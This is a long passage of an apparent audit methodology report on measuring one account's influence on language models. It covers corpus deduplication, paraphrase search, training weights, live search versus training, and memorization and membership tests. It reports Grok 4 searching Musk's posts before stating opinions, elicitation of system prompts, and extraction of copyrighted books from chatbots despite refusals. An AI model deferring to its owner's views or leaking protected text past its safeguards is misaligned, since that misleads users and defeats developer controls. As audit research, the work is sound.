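*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of old Polish texts, uses 8 bands of 8, so a pair with similarity 0.8 has a 77% chance of being compared. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual training corpus, uses 14 bands of 8, which raises the chance to 92%. The auditor can use more bands than the developer did, because missing a copy matters more in an audit than a few unnecessary comparisons.

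Changing one word lowers the measured similarity of a short post much more than that of a long article. A 20-word post has 16 five-word shingles. Changing a word in the middle alters five of them, and the similarity falls to 11/21, or 0.52. The same edit in a 500-word article leaves the similarity at 0.98, so a threshold of 0.8 would catch the edited article but miss the edited post. Character shingles are less sensitive to such edits, and replacing a six-letter word in a 120-character post leaves a similarity of about 0.84.

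The number of copies found can differ several-fold depending on the matching method. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared exact matching with MinHash on 13,197 messages from chatbot users, which are closer to posts than web pages are. Exact matching identified 5.8% of the messages as duplicates and MinHash identified 31.3%, though some of the additional matches may be short messages that only look alike.

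Quotations in longer texts score even lower. If a 500-word article quotes a 20-word post in full, their Jaccard similarity is about 0.03. The auditor should instead measure containment, the share of the post's shingles that appear in the article, which here is 100%. Developers use this measure to keep test questions out of training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a filter that drops a document if it contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-token sequences. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that after MinHash deduplication, about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents were at least half contained in the training set.

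Another option is a search that tolerates replaced, added or missing words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, which combines a suffix array with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. Someone still has to read a sample of the matches, because related words can make different claims. For example, the program gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62.

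### Paraphrases, discussion and stance

Passages that restate A's ideas in different words share few shingles with A's posts. To find them, the auditor can use an embedding model to turn each passage into a vector, then look for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those of A's posts (a high cosine similarity).

The best evidence on this method comes from coding problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's data for reworded versions of test questions. They embedded all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, which took two days on eight high-end graphics processors. A language model then judged whether candidates from the closest 0.1% of matches were real duplicates. Almost none were at the low end of that range, but between 60%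 and 85% were where the similarity exceeded 0.8. The most effective standard filter removed only 6.5% of these duplicates, and a combination of MinHash and 13-token matching removed less than 0.1%.

The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It recognized at least 96% of the equivalent pairs but missed 30% of one type of partial match, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs. These false positives matter when real paraphrases are rare. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are real, a judge with a 5.5% false-positive rate would accept about 54 false ones and at most 20 real ones.

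The auditor can correct for the judge's errors. If the judge accepts a share q of all candidates, a share r of the real paraphrases and a share f of the rest, the estimated share of real paraphrases is (q − f)/(r − f). In this example, q is 7.4%, r is 100% and f is 5.5%, which gives the correct share, 2%. But if the hand-checked sample had given an f of 4.5%, the estimate would have been 3%, so estimating the share accurately when paraphrases are rare requires a large hand-checked sample.

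Embedding a 1% sample of the corpus is enough to estimate how many posts discuss A. The sample would contain about 160 of the 16,000 such posts, and the estimate would usually be within 15% of the truth. It would contain only about one of A's own 100 posts, so the auditor should search for those in the full corpus.

The auditor should then label each quotation or discussion as endorsing, neutral or critical, since a large share of rebuttals means something different from a large share of praise. Two people can label a few hundred random passages without seeing each other's labels, then measure how often they agree. With 400 passages, the share in each category has a margin of error of at most 5 percentage points. A language model can label the rest if it agrees with the human readers about as often as they agree with each other. Sarcasm and bare reposts will be difficult for both people and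 the model to label. Labels should apply to passages rather than whole documents, because an article may endorse one of A's claims and attack another.

### From counts to training weight

To turn these counts into training weight, the auditor needs the number of times each text appeared in training, which is its sampling weight multiplied by the number of epochs, or passes through the data. GPT-3's developers repeated the expanded WebText more than Common Crawl, so a copy of A's post in WebText would have had at least 5.8 times the weight of the same copy in Common Crawl.

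The auditor must also check whether the corpus files already contain the repeats. The developers of the Pile, an older open corpus, deliberately repeated some sources, and Elazar and colleagues found that over 60% of its documents are duplicates. Applying a sampling weight to those documents would count the repetition twice.

FineWeb contains repeats because its developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Deduplicating Li and colleagues' whole state-media collection would shrink it from 118 million articles to 58 million. They kept the larger figure because it reflects the data a model trained on FineWeb would process, and an auditor should do the same.

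### What the search tools and open corpora allow

What's In My Big Data is a toolkit for searching large corpora. It can count the documents that contain a phrase, count identical documents and list the domains that supply the most text. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a similar search system for FineWeb that runs lists of hundreds or thousands of terms and returns the text around each match. The system can therefore handle a long list of an account's aliases, and its results are easy to sample for checking by hand. Neither tool can determine who wrote a phrase first, whether a passage endorses it or how often a model trained on it.

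*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's answer back to its training data. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the data, and keeps the rarest. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. The whole process covers 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

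Because of its ten-document limit, OLMoTrace can't measure how common a passage is, so the auditor should count any suspicious passage with infini-gram. Liu and colleagues also warn against reading the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often kept OLMoTrace from ranking the original first. OLMoTrace would probably have the same trouble with reworded posts.

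All these methods require access to the corpus. The table lists the public indexes from infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram mini's documentation, along with those available on request through *Corpora* on the What's In My Big Data (WIMBD) site.

| Corpus | Approximate size | Existing search access |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 training data | 4.6 trillion tokens | infini-gram, OLMoTrace |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.3 trillion tokens | infini-gram, infini-gram mini |
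| Dolma | 2.6 trillion tokens (version 1.7) | infini-gram, WIMBD |
| RedPajama | 1.4 trillion tokens | infini-gram, WIMBD |
| The Pile | 0.4 trillion tokens | infini-gram, infini-gram mini |
| C4 | 0.2 trillion tokens | infini-gram, WIMBD |
| OpenWebText | 8 billion tokens | WIMBD |
| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 | 65 terabytes of text | infini-gram mini |
| Olmo 3 training data | 7.4 trillion tokens | None listed; download and index |

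Infini-gram can search for a name near a topic word, which helps with common names. By default, the two must be within 100 tokens of each other. If either term has more than 50,000 matches, Infini-gram checks only a random subset, so it may return a count of zero for a combination that does occur.

For a closed model such as Grok, the auditor can only search an open corpus and assume that the developer used something similar. That assumption is weak for an account that posts mostly on one social network, especially if the developer has direct access to that network. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it may have missed the posts. The auditor should first search for a few well-known posts. If none appear, the corpus may still be useful for counting copies and discussion on other sites, but not for estimating what share of the training data the account's own posts make up.

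### Measuring concentration

An account's share is easier to interpret alongside a measure of how concentrated the whole corpus is. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares of all accounts:

H = Σ sᵢ²

The inverse of the index H, 1/H, is the effective number of voices: the number of equally large accounts that would give the same index. If A holds 0.01% of a corpus and 100,000 other accounts split the rest evenly, the effective number is about 99,900. If A holds 5%, it falls to about 399, even though the other 100,000 accounts supply 95% of the text. Because the index squares each share, an account with share s keeps the effective number below 1/s², which is 400 when s is 5%.

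One dominant account therefore sharply lowers the effective number, but the drop doesn't identify the account or show that the others have become less varied. The effective number also depends on how the auditor treats derived text. If each copy or discussion of A counts toward the person who posted it, A's share is 0.01% and the effective number is about 99,900. If all of this text counts toward A, A's share is 2.01% and the effective number is about 2,400. An auditor should report both effective numbers and A's share under each rule.

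### When shared wording does not identify a source

Counting a text as derived from A assumes that it would not exist, or would read differently, without A. Matching words are only partial evidence for this. Lee and colleagues observe that people rarely express an idea in identical words unless one copied the other or both quoted a shared source. A long match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, but A may have copied the other writer, or both may have taken the phrase from a song or a press release.

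If a phrase was already common before A posted it, A is not its origin, though A may have made it more popular. To check, the auditor would compare how often the phrase appeared before and after the post, and look at similar phrases over the same period to see whether the whole topic was growing. Crawl dates are a poor guide to when a text was written, because a crawler may collect a page years later. Distinctive errors are better evidence than dates. If hundreds of texts repeat A's misspelling or wrong figure, they probably got it from A, directly or indirectly.

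Some phrases have no traceable single origin. Political slogans and jokes often develop as different people make small changes. Paraphrases are even harder to trace, since two people can reach the same opinion independently. In these cases, it is more honest to report a range than a single number. If 1,500 of the 4,000 apparent copies name A or link to the original post, the share copied from A is between 0.15% and 0.4%. The lower figure is safer for claims about A's influence, but the upper figure matters more to a developer who wants to reduce the model's exposure to the phrase, because the model trains on all 4,000 copies whoever wrote it first.

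## Separating training from live search and instructions

Even if a corpus contains thousands of copies of account A's posts and a chatbot trained on it shares A's opinions, the copies may not be the cause. A chatbot is a model plus other software, which may search the web when a user asks a question and give the model the results to read. The software usually also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user doesn't normally see. Search results and instructions can make a chatbot echo an account that had no influence on the model's training. The model may also have picked up the opinions in post-training, even if the account barely features in the pretraining corpus.

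Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations, so one that repeats A's views to a fan of A may be adapting to the fan. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured this kind of effect just before the US midterms. In this preliminary audit, 160 people put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side). On average, memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by a small amount, 0.10 standard deviations. An auditor can avoid this effect by using a new account with memory off, but the study's design is still worth copying because it accounts for how much answers to the same question vary under identical settings. The gap between memory-on and memory-off answers was about 0.1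 points larger, on the seven-point scale, than the gap between two memory-off answers.

### Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users of xAI's new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before giving an opinion. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. When Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer referred to Musk's views.

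The most detailed first-hand account comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*. He opened a new account and asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok 4 writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and the app showed him this trace. Grok first wrote that it has no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial topic. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, which returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence", and answered "Israel". The behavior was not consistent. In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

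To check whether the system prompt caused Grok to look up Musk's views, Willison asked Grok to print it, along with the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when someone asks for its opinion, it often checks what Musk thinks. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a trace that fits this guess: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

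Grok also responded differently when Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support". It ran five searches and wrote a long answer with a table of both sides' arguments, instead of the one word requested. This also fits the guess, because the new question isn't about Grok's own view. But Willison reports only one run of each version, and Grok's answers varied between runs.

On July 15, xAI gave much the same explanation. According to its statement, which Willison reproduces, when asked "What do you think?" the model could reason that an AI has no opinions, then search for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a system prompt instruction that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

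Musk's account therefore reached these answers through live search. Training contributed, because the model had to learn who owns xAI, and something in training presumably made it treat the owner's views as relevant. But any of thousands of news articles could have taught it who owns the company, so the searches are very weak evidence of how much weight Musk's posts had in training, whether large or small. The fix xAI described changed the prompt rather than the model, so the tendency could reappear when another company uses the same model with a different prompt.

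A system prompt that a chatbot prints is also imperfect evidence. When Grok 4 Heavy appeared to reveal its prompt, Willison pointed out that it might have searched the web and found the one for regular Grok 4. Prompts change without notice. According to The Independent, xAI's head of engineering said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking for confirmation, and that xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. An auditor should save the date, the prompt and the full trace with every answer.

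### Election recommendations with and without search

A larger study tried to separate search from training by switching search off. On October 21, 2026, Convovo, a research group led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 on races for Congress and governor. It ran the test through the companies' APIs, which let developers connect a model to their own software. *GPT elige demócratas, Grok elige republicanos* (Blanco, 2026) gives the full prompt, which began, "Who should I vote for in the [race]? Name one candidate," and also told the model not to hedge.

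*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) describes the design most clearly, drawing on Convovo's published data and code. Convovo asked each model about each of the 479 races in the main sample three times, with web search on and without naming the candidates. That gave 1,437 answers per model.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose a Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
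| Other candidates | 13 | 24 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) presents the Grok figure as a share of races rather than of those answers. The contrast between the models is still very large when all answers are counted, with GPT choosing a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok choosing a Republican 66% of the time.

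At the request of the news site TechCrunch, the team then repeated the test on 30 races with search off. GPT chose the Democrat in 24, chose a Republican in one and declined to answer in five, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Grok declined in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. In a full run, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was already in its weights (the model's internal parameters), whereas Grok's depended on what it searched for and which sources it found.

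The conclusion about GPT is well supported, though the test can't show whether the preference came from pretraining or post-training. The conclusion about Grok is weaker, because a refusal doesn't show which candidate the model would have favored and three choices are too few to show a lean. When Convovo turned search off, it also added the candidates and their parties to the question. Its code includes a version that keeps the original question with search off, and comparing that with the main test would isolate the effect of search.

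Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. A model chooses its first search terms before it sees any results, so the difference must have started in training or in instructions. Hidden instructions are a real possibility because each request to Grok included about 1,240 extra input tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Antipov (2026) notes in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* that the origin and effect of these tokens are unknown. They might only describe the search tool, which could be tested by checking whether the token count falls when search is off.

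The study also does not show that any single account influenced Grok. X appeared among the sources in 41% of Grok's answers, but that figure covers the whole platform. The mix of sources also seems to depend on the question. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) asked five models a more open question about each of 35 Senate races every day for 18 days, and Grok relied on the New York Times more than any other news outlet.

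### A protocol for separating the causes

The auditor should start with questions on which A's position is unusual, since agreement on a common opinion is no sign of A's influence. The model also has to answer in every condition. If it refuses to recommend a candidate, the auditor could ask it to rate each candidate's policies separately. Each comparison should change only one thing. If the model agrees with A in 50% of answers under one condition and 60% under another, the auditor needs about 390 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those answers should cover many questions, since repeating one question hundreds of times only shows how the model answers that question.

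The auditor runs the same questions with search on and off, and records the search terms and sources. A search that names A, as Grok 4's searches named Musk, shows that the model looked for A's opinion. If a general search returns A's posts, A may just rank well in the search engine. Some products also let the auditor switch individual sources on or off. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) compared Grok 4.1 Fast using web search alone with the same model using web search plus X, on invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. Adding X raised the share of recommendations for Reiwa, a small left-wing party, by 1.9 percentage points and lowered the shares of the two most recommended parties by 1.4 and 1.0 points. The auditor can also turn search off and give every model the same documents, to separate the effect of the search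 terms from that of the results' content. If Grok still favored Republicans after reading the pages that GPT had found, its sources could not fully explain the preference.

Through an API, the auditor can run the questions with no system prompt, with a neutral one, and with the product's own, if the developer publishes it. The auditor can also send a one-word message and check how many input tokens the API reports. A count in the hundreds means the developer is adding text the auditor can't see.

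The auditor can also tell the model that a different company built it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used this approach with OpenAI and Google models. It gave each model either its true identity or a false one in a line of the system instructions, then tested which companies and chief executives the model preferred. With Grok, the auditor would check whether the model stops looking up Musk and starts looking up the supposed owner. The auditor can also run the reverse test by telling an unrelated model that it is Grok. If that model starts searching for Musk's posts, the behavior doesn't require any special exposure to those posts in training.

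If A invents a nickname for a politician after the model's training ended and the chatbot uses it, the nickname must have come from search, instructions or the conversation. This test works best with new words and factual errors, because a model could guess A's opinion on a new subject from A's older opinions. Developers may also update a model without announcing it, which would make the test unreliable.

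**Base model against assistant.** A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so the auditor should give both models the same unfinished sentence and compare two endings. Ending a states A's claim and ending b states a rival claim:

D = log P(a | sentence) − log P(b | sentence)

D is positive if the model gives the ending with A's claim a higher probability than the rival ending. The effect of post-training is D for the assistant minus D for the base model. For example, the base model might give A's ending a probability of 0.02 and the rival 0.04, while the assistant gives them 0.06 and 0.03. D then rises from −0.69 to 0.69, so post-training made A's claim four times as likely relative to its rival. Raw text is an unusual input for an assistant, so the auditor should also test the assistant in its normal chat format.

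Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. If they share the checkpoints from before and after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the auditor can repeat the comparison on each one to find the stage at which D changed. If D changed during post-training, A's posts could still be the cause, because developers can use them at that stage too, as xAI may do with public X posts.

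In the table below, an echo means that the model agrees with A more often than comparable models do.

| Result | Most likely explanation | Can an outsider test this on a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Echo appears only with memory on | The chatbot is adapting to the user | Yes, if users can turn memory off |
| Echo appears only with search on | Search results, or the model's choice of searches | Yes, if search can be turned off |
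| Model refuses to answer with search off | Unclear; ask a different question | Yes |
| Echo disappears with a different system prompt | Developer's instructions | Only for the parts of the prompt the outsider can replace |
| Echo follows the identity in the prompt | Model defers to its supposed owner | Partly, since hidden text may reveal its real identity |
| Echo is present in the assistant but not the base model | Post-training | No |
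| Echo appears between two checkpoints | The training stage between them | No |
| Echo is already present in the base model | Pretraining on A's posts, on derived text or on people who agree with A | No |

Several causes can operate at once, so an echo that weakens with search off but doesn't disappear probably has more than one.

An outside auditor of a closed product can establish only that an echo survives when memory and search are off and the system prompt and identity are changed. The echo is then probably in the model's weights, unless the developer is adding hidden text. The auditor can't tell whether it came from pretraining or post-training without the developer's base model and checkpoints. If the developer won't share them, it could run those two comparisons itself on the auditor's questions and publish D for each checkpoint without releasing the model.

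## Testing what a model has memorized from a repeated source

After ruling out search and instructions, the auditor can test whether the model memorized account A's wording during training. A model has memorized a text if it can reproduce the text, or gives it unusually high probability, because the text was in its training data. Reproducing the text, which researchers call extraction, is the stronger evidence. But a model can memorize a text without ever reciting it, so the auditor should also check probabilities if the developer makes them available.

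### How repetition produces memorization

Each repetition of a text in training makes its tokens slightly more probable. The probability that the model will recite a passage of n tokens is the product of the token probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Small gains in the probability of each token have a large effect on recitation. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the model will recite the passage about once in 200 attempts. If repetition raises each probability to 99%, it will do so about 60% of the time.

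In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They gave each model the start of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. For passages that appeared 2 to 900 times in the corpus, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The success rate also rose roughly with the logarithm of model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points, and the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

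These percentages are useful only for showing trends, because the researchers deliberately chose many heavily duplicated passages. To check that the models had not simply predicted the text without memorizing it, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. An auditor needs the same kind of control, since a model may be able to complete a formulaic post that was not in its training data.

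Removing duplicates reduces memorization. When Lee and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model generate text without a prompt, over 1% of the tokens belonged to passages copied from its training data. Deduplicating the data before training cut that rate about tenfold. The duplicates included a 61-word sentence of wedding-décor marketing that appeared 61,036 times in C4.

Newer work has shown that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, not just on the number of copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 or 500 billion tokens after inserting book passages, biographies and other texts between 0 and 256 times. A password that appeared once was easier to recover from a model trained on the smaller corpus. Training weight, which is a share, is therefore a better guide to what a model has memorized from account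 A than a raw count of posts and copies.

Wei and colleagues also inserted texts at different stages of training and found that models could forget a text once it stopped appearing in the training data. This would matter most for a model that went through continued pretraining on newer text. With shuffled data, as in an ordinary run, A's old posts would be spread throughout the run.

The researchers chose at random which texts to repeat and how often. That rules out a problem with real quotations. People quote lines that are short, striking or easy to remember, and a model might memorize those lines more easily even without the extra copies.

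### Near copies

Deduplication catches exact copies more reliably than altered ones, so the auditor needs to know how much altered copies contribute to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested this with copyright traps, which are artificial passages that an author can plant in a work to find out later whether a developer trained on it. For each of 100 public-domain books, they generated a 100-token passage and inserted ten copies of it. One copy was always exact. In the other nine they replaced some tokens, usually in different places each time. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the 100 books.

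To detect memorization, they calculated the model's loss on the original version of each passage. The loss is the average of how surprising the model finds each token:

L = −(1/n) Σ log pₜ

The researchers divided the tested model's loss on each passage by a second model's loss, because some passages are easy for any model to predict. A low ratio suggests that the passage was in the training data. They then compared the ratios for the 100 planted passages with those for 100 similar passages they had left out.

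Auditors usually report the result of such a comparison as an AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen passage that was left out. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. With 100 passages of each kind there are 10,000 pairs, so an AUC of 0.87 means that the test ranks about 8,700 of them correctly. The share of individual passages that the test classifies correctly is a different figure, which depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

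| Copies of each passage in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| One exact copy | 0.59 |

Replacing 4 tokens in 100 made very little difference. Even with a third of the tokens replaced, the nine altered copies made the passage easier to detect than a single copy did. But AUC does not rise in proportion to the number of copies, so the table doesn't show how much one altered copy contributes to detection.

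In the later version of this work, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC as a set of altered ones. They tested four small models from different developers. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and a copy with half of them replaced was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting tokens reduced memorization less than replacing them. In GPT-Neo, a copy with ten random tokens inserted after every 20 original ones was worth 0.70 of an exact copy, which suggests that an article can break up a quotation with comments and still reinforce the model's memory of it.

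Paraphrases written by three language models contributed much less. Each was worth between 0.13 and 0.34 of an exact copy, and those that shared more words with the original were worth more. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which garbled its meaning, was still worth 0.43. Memory for wording therefore seems to depend mainly on shared words. If the same is true of larger models, people who quote A will strengthen the model's memory of A's posts much more than people who discuss A in their own words, though the discussion may still teach the model what A believes. Shilov and colleagues gave existing models further training, and they caution that the balance could differ in larger models trained from scratch.

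They also looked for near copies in SlimPajama, a web corpus whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. For 100 passages that each still appeared about 1,000 times, they found around 4,000 more versions of each within 14 token edits of the original. Removing every exact match of 50 tokens or more would still have left an average of 2,500 near copies per passage within 20 edits. Some of these were templates, such as Wikipedia's almost identical articles on French communes, so quotations of a real account may follow a different pattern.

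As a rough calculation, suppose each of account A's posts has 30 exact copies and 10 with a tenth of the words changed, and each altered copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy. If deduplication removes all 30 exact copies, the total, including the original, falls from the equivalent of 37 exact copies to 7, or by about 80%. But if recall rises with the logarithm of that total, about 54% of the increase due to repetition remains (log 7 / log 37). The true figure for short posts could be quite different, since the 0.6 comes from passages of 100 tokens.

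### Evidence from books

Books are the best-studied example of sources that many people quote. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 571 works of fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing a single character's name, hid the name and asked the model to supply it. The task is nearly impossible without knowing the book. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time, and a researcher who tried it from the passages alone got none right. GPT-4 supplied the correct name for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter novel, but only 2.6% of those from Pulitzer Prize nominees.

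Chang and colleagues then searched the web and two open corpora for ten-word sequences from each book. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and the number of matches ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, depending on where they searched. For later books, most still in copyright, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. Many matches for copyrighted books came from short excerpts on review sites and in study guides, so a model could have learned much of a book's text without training on a full copy.

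The correlation does not show that the web copies caused the recall. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both, since a popular book is also more likely to be in a developer's book collection. The same problem would affect any comparison between famous and obscure accounts. Another of their results suggests that memorized sources affect a model more widely. When GPT-4 got a name wrong, the name it gave was more likely to be associated with a book it had memorized than with one it hadn't.

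Researchers can measure how much of a particular book an open-weight model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens of a book after seeing the previous 50, and repeated this for overlapping passages throughout the book. They measured how much of the book lay in passages whose probability exceeded a threshold.

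With a threshold of 1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 91% of the first Harry Potter novel but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Both books were in its training data and in that of Pythia 12B, a smaller model, which had memorized less than half a percent of either. A model's failure to recall A's posts is therefore weak evidence that they were missing from its corpus.

When a developer reports a low overall memorization rate, an auditor still knows almost nothing about how much the model memorized from one heavily repeated account. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained George Orwell's *1984*, yet it had memorized nearly all of that book.

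Commercial products are harder to test because their developers often train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter the output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still recovered long stretches of text from four products in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and recovered nothing.

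Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between products, so the four figures should not be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a poor measure of how much it had memorized. An auditor who asks a chatbot to complete A's posts may also get refusals, and should record them separately from wrong answers.

### Why short posts need a different standard

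A match has to be long before it counts as evidence of memorization. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the accepted minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Many social media posts are shorter than that, so a model could recite one of A's posts in full without meeting the standard.

Lowering the threshold creates false matches. Cooper mainly criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Its main measure counted any run of five words that matched the book. According to Cooper, 24 of the paper's 243 book-model combinations scored 20% to 51% even though no single output reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to match. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a capable model could have produced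 short matches from names and phrases in the summary. Cooper argues that the paper lacked the controls needed to tell whether matches were false, not that all of them were.

Cooper allows that many short matches could together support a valid claim if the researchers ran the same procedure on text the model could not have memorized. This is the most practical approach for an account. The auditor would test several hundred of A's posts and a set of control posts by the same rules, then draw conclusions from the difference between the two match rates.

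### Tests for a closed corpus

An auditor who can't search the training data has five main options, which differ in what they can establish and how much cooperation they require.

| Test | Question | Access needed | Comparison text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Can the model finish A's posts? | Text output; probabilities also help | Similar posts by A or by others |
| Membership inference | Was a particular post in the training data? | Probabilities for text the auditor supplies | Posts known to be absent |
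| User-level inference | Did the developer train on A's writing at all? | Probabilities for text the auditor supplies | Writing by comparable accounts |
| Dataset inference | Was a collection of A's posts in the training data? | Probabilities, and A's unpublished writing | Unpublished writing of the same kind |
| Planted markers | Did the developer train on pages containing a marker? | Probabilities, and control over what A publishes | Markers that A never published |

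Some tests require the model's probabilities, which is a serious obstacle. Ahmed and colleagues had no probabilities for the four products they tested, so an outside auditor of a chatbot may be limited to completion tests.

#### Completion with matched controls

The auditor shows the model the first half of each post and checks whether it produces the second half. Posts with unusual wording work best, and the prompt must not give away words from the ending. Matching can be exact or approximate. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) describes approximate matching as treating two texts as identical if they are within a set number of edits of each other. Approximate matching is better for a product that may block or slightly alter exact quotations, as long as the auditor applies the same rule to the controls.

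The test statistic is the model's completion rate on A's posts minus its completion rate on control posts. If the model completes 30 of 200 posts from A and 10 of 200 control posts, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points.

The meaning of that difference depends on the controls. Posts that A wrote after the model's training ended show how well the model can guess A's endings from habit and style. The developer may also have trained on posts by less popular accounts on the same subjects and dates, so a higher completion rate for A than for those accounts would suggest that the model has memorized A's posts better than those of ordinary accounts. This second comparison is more relevant to an audit of reach.

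A's later posts are not perfect controls, because they cover newer events. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can reduce this problem by comparing each post with nine rewordings of the same meaning and length, and counting how often the original has the highest probability of the ten. Chance alone would give 10%, but the original may win more often simply because it reads more naturally, so the auditor repeats the test with posts from after the training period. If the original wins for 40% of the older posts and 15% of the newer ones, the 25-point gap is evidence of memorization. Differences in topic and date matter much less because the test compares each post only with versions of itself.

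#### Membership inference

A membership test uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. The ratio of losses in the mosaic memory experiments is a standard example. An auditor would calculate this ratio for each of A's posts and for posts that the developer certainly did not use, then report the AUC.

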